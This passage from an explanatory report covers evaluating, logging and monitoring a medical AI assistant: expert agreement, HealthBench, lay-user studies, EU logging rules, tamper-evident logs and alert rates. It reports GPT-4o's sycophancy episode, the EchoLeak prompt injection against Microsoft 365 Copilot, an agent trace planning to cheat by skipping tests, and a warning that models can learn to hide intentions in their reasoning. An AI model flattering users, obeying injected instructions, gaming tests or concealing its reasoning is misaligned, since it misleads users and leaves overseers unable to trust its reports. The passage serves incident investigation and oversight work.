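They agree on 80 letters, which sounds good. But both accept most letters, so they would often agree even if they never read one. Cohen's kappa, which the Stanford researchers used to check their automated graders, corrects for this:

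κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If A accepted 82% of letters at random and B accepted 78% at random, both would accept 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.640 of them and both would reject 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040, so *p*ₑ is about 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Agreement was weak on rejections. Of the 30 letters that at least one clinician rejected, both rejected only 10.

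The same pattern occurs in real tests. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a language model judged whether counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, which is "fair" on a common scale.

With 100 letters, the kappa of 0.38 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62. Kappa also depends on how common bad letters are. If the clinicians had both accepted 45 letters and both rejected 35, with the same 20 disagreements, agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be about 0.60. Kappa also has several versions. *CQA-Eval* used Randolph's, which assumes that chance would spread the verdicts evenly over the categories, and which also gives 0.60 for the original 100 letters. Readers can calculate any of these figures if the record contains the four counts.

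Agreement between experts varies widely with the question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, had two experts rate 60 responses. Their kappa was 0.80 on whether a response soothed the user, but 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view.

Experts can disagree widely even when they share a scoring guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same guide to rate 360 AI-written responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers typically treat 0.40 as the minimum. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. But clinicians reached about 0.77 when they rated chatbot conversations for *AI Chatbot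 Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), so the subject alone does not explain the poor agreement. Those clinicians chose between categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which may be easier to apply consistently than the psychiatrists' five-point scale.

### Settling disagreements and keeping them

Experts usually judge each case independently, then discuss the cases on which they differ and either agree on a final verdict or ask a third expert to decide. The two evaluators in *MiraMind* (2025), a test of mental health reasoning, followed this procedure and agreed on 83% to 92% of their judgments before any discussion. A provider that keeps only the final verdicts cannot calculate this initial agreement rate, and its experts will appear to have agreed on every case.

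The original verdicts also show how much the result depends on the judges. In the invented test, 70 letters satisfy both clinicians and 90 satisfy at least one. Discussion could put the final pass rate between 70% and 90%, depending partly on which clinician argues better or is senior.

Sometimes a disagreement between testers is itself a useful finding. Suppose B rejected seven of the 12 letters that A accepted because they told the family doctor to "monitor kidney function" without saying when. A found this normal because hospital doctors write it all the time, but B is the one who has to act on it. A majority vote with a second surgeon would have hidden the problem. From the written reasons, the provider can see that its scoring guide needs another requirement.

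Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found similar differences of principle. One put safety before everything else, another wanted to keep the user engaged and another stressed the user's culture. If one gives a response 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, a judgment neither holds. The researchers therefore recommend methods that preserve disagreement. That is sound advice for keeping records, but a provider still has to decide whether to release the system. It could decide in advance that a letter fails if even one expert rejects it for a dangerous error.

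### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tries to use expert judgment on a large scale. According to HLTH (2025), 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations, and the system under test must answer the last message in each. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, for what a good answer should include or avoid. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the conversations came from people trying to make models fail. The rest were generated automatically.

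A language model, GPT-4.1, then checks each answer against the criteria, so OpenAI can reuse the physicians' work for every new model. This greatly reduces the cost, but the physicians' disagreements carry over into the grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time.

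Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the cause of the disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few physicians would hardly help. In the psychiatrists' study, by contrast, some raters consistently gave higher marks than others. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Test designers can write cases with clearer and more complete information, but this would remove only a small part of the disagreement, since most of it was specific to individual cases and nothing the researchers measured could explain it.

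By April 2025, OpenAI's models scored higher than physicians' answers on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work, including documentation. About a third of its examples come from physicians' red teaming, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 in that product scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI tested its own models on a benchmark it built, but it has published the data so that others can repeat the comparison.

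Before launching the product, OpenAI had physicians try it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work. The physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Before adopting the product, a hospital would most want to read the other 0.4%, which is about 28 responses if the physicians rated one per conversation.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers, so nobody graded their own work. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the newer GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' answers. OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses. A small provider cannot review that many, but it can have different people write the reference answers and do the grading.

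### What experts miss about ordinary users

An expert describes symptoms the way a doctor would want to hear them, but an ordinary user may not. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study that provides the clearest evidence of this difference. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 members of the British public had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

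| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that people using a language model chose no better course of action than the control group. They were worse at naming the condition, which people using search engines did more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

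Bean and colleagues found that users often did not know which details to give, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when they received both. Two participants described the same bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o. The model correctly told the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but it suggested that the one who wrote "terrible headache" rest in a dark room. A doctor testing the model would probably have used the first phrase, which is the textbook description, and missed the problem.

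The three models date from 2024, and later ones are much more capable. It is less clear whether they work better with the public, because the tests of newer models in 2026 mostly used written or simulated patients. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three of that year's models vague opening messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When instructed to ask questions first, the models did this in none of 12 runs. Prompting did not fix the problem in Hua, Na and Ayubcha's *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tested 11 models on a larger set of cases. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the prompted models' responses did so.

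The format of a test can also affect its results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the ChatGPT Health test with other models and traced some of the failures to the test's exam-style questions. None of this work repeats the Oxford study's comparison between people with and without a model, so it does not show how far the gap has closed.

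A test needs ordinary users, but they are poor judges of medical accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots favourably and saw little difference between them. A sensible test has users work with the system and experts judge the outcome.

The users of the invented assistant are doctors, but its errors can still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 questions with a language model. The invitation did not disclose that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. The provider should therefore watch tired junior doctors use the assistant on a night shift, and have a pharmacist check the letters the doctors sign.

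### When metrics outweigh the testers' doubts

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

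OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impression and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

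The user trial results were less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this probably favoured agreeable answers. Its user trials rely on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to win approval would be expected to do well in them.

The testers were experienced model designers, not psychologists or doctors. They knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, but the dangers the company later described included emotional dependence and harm to mental health. A clinician might have recognised the problem sooner, though OpenAI's account doesn't show whether this is true.

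The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight than it was at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that odd models are common during development and that there are on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release. If every vague doubt stopped a launch, a company would release very little. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment, even when user trials look good. Its account omits how many testers had doubts and who made the decision, both of which an internal record should include.

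A provider can also test a tester's doubt before deciding whether to release the system. Suppose clinician B says the invented letters "sound too sure of themselves", while the product manager points to good scores and wants to release the system. The provider records B's words, the letters that prompted them, and the manager's name and reasons. It then prepares 20 files in which the diagnosis is uncertain. If 14 of the resulting letters turn "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the provider has an error it can measure, correct and retest.

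## Logging what the system does in operation

When doctors use the hypothetical discharge-letter assistant on real patients, there are no prewritten correct answers to check its drafts against. If someone later questions a letter, the main evidence is the event log. The software has to log events as they happen, because a day later the same request may produce a different draft and the patient's file may have changed.

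### What the log of one letter contains

In the earlier example, the assistant wrote "No known allergies" in a letter about a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The table shows the log for that letter. The software writes several entries because the doctor signs some minutes after the draft appears. The letter number links the entries.

| Field | Entry for the invented letter |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Letter L-20731, patient P-5502, doctor D-118 |
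| Time | 15 May; request at 16:42:07, draft on screen at 16:42:31, signature at 16:49:55 |
| System and model | Assistant 2.5 with its code identifier; dated version of the model; company hosting it |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; safety filters on; internet access off |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the instruction text |
| Input | Request for a discharge letter, with the doctor's typed notes |
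| Retrieved material | Medicines: six items. Laboratory results: 14 items. Allergies: the database replied "OK" and sent an empty field |
| Output | Full text of the draft, including "No known allergies" |
| Human edits | The doctor moved the follow-up visit from two weeks to ten days and left the allergy line unchanged |
| Errors | None |

The database returned a success status, so the software registered no error. A hospital that logged only errors would have no log entry for this letter. Because the software also logs what it retrieves, an investigator can see that the allergy never reached the model, and that the model then wrote that the patient had none.

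The log need only record the version number of the system's instructions if the provider keeps every old version. Changing the instructions can change a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

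The log should include both the draft and the signed letter. With only the signed letter, nobody could tell whether the assistant or the doctor wrote a false sentence. The assistant's and the database's clocks must also agree. If one runs three minutes fast, the draft may seem to come before the request for allergies, and the investigator will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator needs organisational context, such as design changes, the safeguards in place and who approved what. That information belongs in the change record and the list of known risks, where the investigator can find the relevant entries using the version numbers in the log.

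### Agents and their tools

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser, a booking system or an e-mail account. Its final message may show little of what it did. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. An investigator needs a record of every command and its result to explain such a case.

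Suppose the provider of the invented assistant later splits it into two agents, one that writes letters and one that books follow-up tests. A patient has just started the blood thinner warfarin and needs a blood test in three days. The log for 20 May contains these calls:

| Time | Agent | Call | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Letter writer | Read medicines list, patient P-6120 | Read only, with the doctor's login | Warfarin, started 18 May |
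| 09:14:20 | Letter writer | Ask scheduler for a blood test "in 3 weeks" | May send requests to the scheduler | Request accepted |
| 09:14:23 | Scheduler | Book blood test for 10 June | May book but not cancel, with the ward's account | Booked |

The scheduler did what the letter writer asked. Without the column naming the agent, a technician might spend a day repairing the scheduler. The permissions matter because an agent with more access than its task requires can do more damage, and an attacker can exploit that access.

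Ezell and colleagues propose that developers also record the tool's state before, during and after each call, any error codes, and how the agent gained access (for example, with the user's password or through an account it created itself). The log may still lack some facts. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

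Systems with many agents are harder to trace. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems built for agents may not support an investigation. They store what an agent needs for its next step, and the agent may shorten or overwrite it. A provider should therefore keep a separate event log that the agents can't edit.

### Matching possible causes to evidence

Developers can decide what to log by asking which explanations they would want to test after a failure. Ezell and colleagues built their framework this way, drawing on accident investigation methods from fields such as aviation. In their framework, an incident occurs when decisions made during development and conditions at the time of use lead to a visible error by the agent, which then leads to harm. The table summarizes the framework.

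| Possible cause | Example | Information that helps to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| System: training data, feedback and learning methods | People rating answers preferred agreeable ones to correct ones | System documentation; record of changes to the training |
| System: standing instructions and the code around the model | A filter misses a malicious instruction | Text of the instructions; logs of each software component; change records |
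| Context: the task, the tools and the available information | A vague request, an unavailable tool or a false web page | User's request; retrieved material; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error: observation, understanding, decision or action | The agent overlooks an input, misreads it, chooses a bad plan or carries out a good one badly | Reasoning traces; responses and actions |

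Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Reasoning traces, responses, actions and time stamps can also help test for the other causes in the table.

The invented blood test shows how the framework works. British doctors often write "3/7" for three days and "3/52" for three weeks. If the letter-writing agent was instructed to use three weeks when it found no date, the cause lies in the system. If the doctor wrote "3/52" by mistake, the cause lies in the context. If the doctor wrote "3/7" and the agent took it for three weeks, the agent misunderstood its input. An investigator can tell these causes apart only if the log contains the instructions and the doctor's note as the agent received it.

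Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. The public accounts show that the software around the model stopped neither the hidden instructions nor the leak, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. To check the repair, the investigator would also need the change records for Copilot's defences.

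A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In one OpenAI test, an agent's trace showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for bad intentions in its trace can teach it to hide them. An investigator should treat a trace as a lead and check it against the model's inputs and actions.

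Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but analyse only one incident, EchoLeak, in full. They did not test whether investigators who use the framework find causes more often. They note that its categories overlap and omit causes specific to one field, so a hospital would have to add its own, such as ambiguous medical shorthand.

### Making tampering visible

A log is weak evidence if people whose mistakes it might reveal can rewrite it. In the hypothetical hospital, the technician who renamed the allergy field could change the logged reply from an empty field to "penicillin", and the model would then appear to have received the allergy information and ignored it.

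Chained hashes make such a change visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody has published a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The software calculates the hash of each log entry from its text and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

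Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means that the software joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. A change to one entry therefore alters its hash and every later one, as these invented and shortened hashes illustrate:

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for allergies sent | 7c1e | 7c1e |
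| 2 | Reply "OK", field empty | b94a | 03d7 |
| 3 | Draft shown to doctor | e5f2 | 91c8 |

If the technician changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the hashes will find a mismatch at entry 2. A more careful technician could also replace all the later hashes, making the chain look intact. The hospital can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the provider or a notary. In this example the outsider holds e5f2, while the altered log ends in 91c8.

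Somebody could still rewrite, unnoticed, any entries made after the last outside copy. The invented hospital sends about 110 letters a day, so daily copies leave up to a day's letters exposed. Hourly copies reduce this to about five on average.

An intact chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, because a faulty program can log a false reply with a valid hash. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, although staff can compare the number of letters in the log with the number that doctors signed. A broken chain shows that something changed, but the hospital needs a record of who opened the log to identify the person responsible, and a backup to restore the original text.

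Chaining also makes it harder to delete personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The software can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that staff can later delete the text and still verify the rest. But a plain hash of a short text is easy to reverse. A computer with a good graphics card can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit patient numbers within minutes and see which one matches. The software should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text.

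### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its daily operation. These rules would cover the invented assistant only if it is classed as high-risk.

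The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other high-risk systems. Two hospitals could therefore both comply even if one's logs were much less useful to an investigator.

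Article 19 sets the six-month minimum described earlier for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, so it may need to be longer. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can override the minimum, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 contains the same exception. These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

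Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which ISO is developing with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft. The draft requires a system to write log entries during routine operation, when automated checks run and when people intervene. For an error, the log must contain the code, message, severity and context, followed by the response, such as retries, warnings to users and recovery. The draft doesn't prescribe a format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

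In the hypothetical allergy case, the detailed error fields would have stayed empty because no component reported an error, but the entries from routine operation would have exposed the fault.

The standard is not yet final. National bodies had until February 2026 to vote on the draft, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in early December.

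A European companion, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates logging to the Act. The May 2026 draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. For example, the invented provider might add a specific entry for any empty reply after the allergy incident. The two bodies aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), but in May 2026 they were still collecting comments on this one.

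Even after publication, the European standard will have legal weight only once the Commission has checked that it reflects the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities will then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The first standard listed under the Act, in October 2026, concerned quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider designing a log now can use the drafts as a checklist but not as proof of compliance.

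### Logging everything or a sample

A sample is enough to estimate how often something happens, but investigating an incident requires the entries for one particular patient. In the invented case, the pharmacist noticed one letter with the empty allergy reply, and staff found 31 more by searching the log. If the hospital had logged a random 10% of letters, it would have had only a 10% chance of having the entries for the first patient. The sample would very probably have contained at least one of the 32 letters, since the chance of missing them all is 0.9³², or about 3%. But on average it would have contained only about three, and the other patients would have kept a dangerous letter in their files.

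Storage space is seldom a good reason to log only a sample of text. At a hypothetical 200 kilobytes per letter, full logs of 40,000 letters a year take up 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that save screen images need far more space. For a hospital, the main drawback of logging everything is that it creates a second copy of patients' medical histories.

The hospital could log a few short fields for every letter, such as the time, the versions, error codes and whether each reply was empty, and apply stricter rules to the full text. The short fields alone would have identified all 32 letters. They would not have shown what the assistant wrote, but the signed letters are in the patients' files.

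### How long to keep the log

Some errors go unnoticed for more than six months. A patient whose letter wrongly lists no penicillin allergy may not need penicillin until the following year. If the hospital has deleted the log by then, it can still correct the letter but can no longer find the cause or the other patients affected.

Companies that host models may delete their part of the logs much sooner. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a customer with such an agreement doesn't log the model's inputs and outputs itself, there will be no record of them.

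Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can spend money from a user's account.

The extension works only if someone can stop the automatic deletion quickly. When the invented ward opens its incident record on 16 May, a technician should preserve all entries since the database update on 14 May, not only those for one letter, so that the hospital can find the other patients. The technician should also preserve the entries from the week before the update, which show what a normal allergy reply looked like. The hospital also has to ask the provider to preserve its entries before their deletion date, and to pass the same request to the model's host.

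### Privacy and access

Privacy law, however, limits what a hospital can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection and requires organisations to collect no more personal data than a purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The chance that a draft might be needed one day is a weak justification for storing every draft indefinitely. But deleting everything immediately can also harm patients, because when an error is found in one letter, the hospital could not find the other people whose letters contain it.

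Replacing names with codes reduces the danger less than one might expect. Suppose an outsider obtains the invented log without names and knows a neighbour's age, sex and day of discharge. About 110 patients go home each day. If they were spread evenly over the 180 combinations of 90 ages and two sexes, the chance that no other patient shared the neighbour's age and sex would be (1 − 1/180)¹⁰⁹, or about 54%. Real patients cluster at older ages, which lowers that figure, but knowing the ward or diagnosis as well would raise it. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research on attacks that identify people in data even after an organisation has removed or grouped the identifying details.

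Redacting sensitive details before sharing the log can also remove evidence of errors. In one of the invented errors, the assistant confused two patients with the same surname. If the software replaces every name with "NAME", nobody can see the confusion. Giving each patient a separate code would show that the assistant mixed up P-5502 and P-5519, but not that they share a surname. To see that, an investigator needs the list that links codes to names, which the hospital should store apart from the log.

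Ezell and colleagues propose different levels of access. An incident report would contain redacted logs, while developers and deployers would keep the full versions for investigators who ask. If a severe incident justified it, investigators could examine the model itself, for example on the company's premises. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and it allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

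The invented hospital could combine these compromises as follows. The six-month period is the EU minimum for high-risk systems, and the other periods are examples.

| Part of the log | Who may read it | How long the hospital keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Short fields: times, versions, error codes, empty replies | Technicians at the hospital and the provider | Five years |
| Full notes, retrieved material and drafts | A named investigator, for a named incident | Six months |
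| List linking codes to patients | Hospital records office | As long as the short fields |
| Entries preserved after an incident | Investigators of that incident | Until the investigation and any legal claims end |

The software should also log each time someone reads the full text, so that staff who look up a neighbour or a celebrity leave a trace.

The log also records doctors' actions, for example that doctor D-118 took seven minutes to sign and overlooked the allergy line. A manager could use such entries to rank doctors by speed, and doctors who fear this may stop using the assistant or avoid reporting its errors. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The hospital could use that notice to state who may read the doctors' entries and to rule out using them in performance reviews.

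## Noticing failures and deciding which are incidents

The invented discharge-letter assistant's event log contained empty allergy replies from the morning of 14 May, but nobody looked for them until a pharmacist phoned two days later. A log helps only if a program or a person notices the right entries. Staff then have to decide how serious the failure is, because a misspelt street name needs less attention than a false statement that a patient has no penicillin allergy.

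### How failures come to light

Automatic monitors are programs that track a running system and raise an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit. The simplest count errors, delays or empty replies, and one of these would have exposed the allergy fault on the first morning. Others use a classifier, a model trained to sort text, to classify each output. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers combine monitors in layers. Fast filters check inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower classifiers check whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for failures the fast filters may have missed.

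Performance figures can show a decline even when no single letter looks alarming. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital normally correct the medicines list in 4% of drafts, or about 31 of the 770 letters in a week. The hospital could set its alarm three standard deviations above that average, at 770 × 0.04 + 3√(770 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 47 corrections. Chance alone would push the count past 47 roughly once in ten years. The count would pass the limit in about 97% of weeks if the error rate doubled to 8%, but in only about 40% of weeks if it rose to 6%. A drop in corrections is also worth investigating, since the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts closely.

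Staff and users notice problems that nobody thought to monitor, but only if the output looks wrong to them. A family doctor will query a letter that gives two different doses of the same drug, but probably not one that omits a drug the hospital has just started. People also need an easy way to report problems, such as a button on the editing screen and a telephone number in every letter. Few complaints may mean that the system is working well or that people don't know where to complain.

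Reviewing stored logs can find errors that nobody reported. A pharmacist at the invented hospital could compare 50 random letters a month with the patients' files. If the pharmacist finds no errors in 50 letters, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. If there are none in 600 letters over a year, that upper limit falls to about 0.5%. Staff can also search old log entries for a newly discovered fault, which is how they found the other 31 letters with an empty allergy reply.

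Some failures become known only through outsiders, such as patients, researchers and journalists. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the provider and the deployer may both be unable to detect harm that is spread thinly across many people. Someone affected then has to report it, perhaps to the deployer, the police or a newspaper.

### Who noticed the failures at Microsoft

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people, rather than automated monitors, detect faults. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI, and the same number from other cloud services, from Microsoft's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024. Company policy prevented them from publishing the exact counts. The database covers services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access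 to GPT models, and it defines an "incident" as a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone.

People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in the other services. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the immaturity of the generative AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Invalid answers were often discovered by users. A service can return a fluent wrong answer without any technical error, so a monitor that counts errors will miss it.

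The share of failures that the monitors missed was probably higher than 38.3%, because a failure that nobody noticed never entered the database.

The researchers then read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and sorted them:

| Question | Share of the severe incidents |
|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Slow or unavailable service 49.8%; failed deployment 35.7%; invalid output 14.5% |
| What was the main cause? | Infrastructure 27.2%; settings 24.5%; code bugs 21.5%; incorrect use by customers 14.1%; operators' errors 12.7% |
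| What ended the incident? | Improvised fix 22.4%; recovery without intervention 19.7%; return to an earlier version 15.2%; changed settings 13.0%; infrastructure repair or extra capacity 12.1%; action by customers or partners 10.0%; new code 7.6% |

In some of these incidents, faulty graphics processors, the chips that run the model, produced gibberish, so a strange answer does not always come from a flaw in the model.

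Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Under time pressure, they usually restored the service first with a faster method, such as rolling back to an earlier version. The original bug may therefore remain after an incident is marked "mitigated", so a reader of the record should check whether anyone later fixed it.

Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control as other incidents. Those that monitors detected ended sooner than those that people reported, partly because many alerts included a link to a troubleshooting guide. A hospital can easily do the same by attaching a page of instructions to each alert.

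The causes assigned to the incidents are less certain than the percentages suggest. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently and reached kappas of about 0.9, but they repeated the exercise several times and reported the round with the best agreement. They also gave each incident only one cause, even if several contributed. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so the 38.3% is a poor estimate for a hospital today, though it is still a reason not to rely on monitors alone.

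### Why most alerts can be false

Rare faults cause trouble even for a good monitor. Suppose a system produces one million outputs a day, of which 100 are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, a total of 10,089, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is:

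*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *s* is the share of faulty outputs that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Catching every faulty output would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good output in 11,000.

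If a person needs three minutes to check an alert, 10,089 alerts take 504 hours, which is a day's work for 63 people. The provider can raise the monitor's threshold to flag only the clearest cases, or run a second, slower check on everything the monitor flags. The table compares the two options using invented rates. The stricter monitor catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 0.01% of good ones. The second check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones.

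| Setting | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alerts | Alerts that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 hours |
| Stricter monitor | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% | 8 hours |
| Sensitive monitor and second check | 86 | 14 | 200 | 30% | 14 hours |

The stricter monitor needs one person instead of 63 but misses 30 more faults a day. That may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for denied allergies, so each type of fault should have its own threshold. The second check looks like the best option here, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If unfamiliar drug names cause errors in both, the second check will confirm the first one's false alerts.

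Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to the US Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to sift through (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

At the invented hospital, which sends about 110 letters a day, the sensitive monitor would raise about one false alert a day. The doctor editing the letter could check it on the spot. But a real alert would appear only about once in 100 days, and by then the doctors may have learned to dismiss alerts without reading them. Showing the suspicious sentence next to the patient's data would make checking an alert properly almost as quick as dismissing it.

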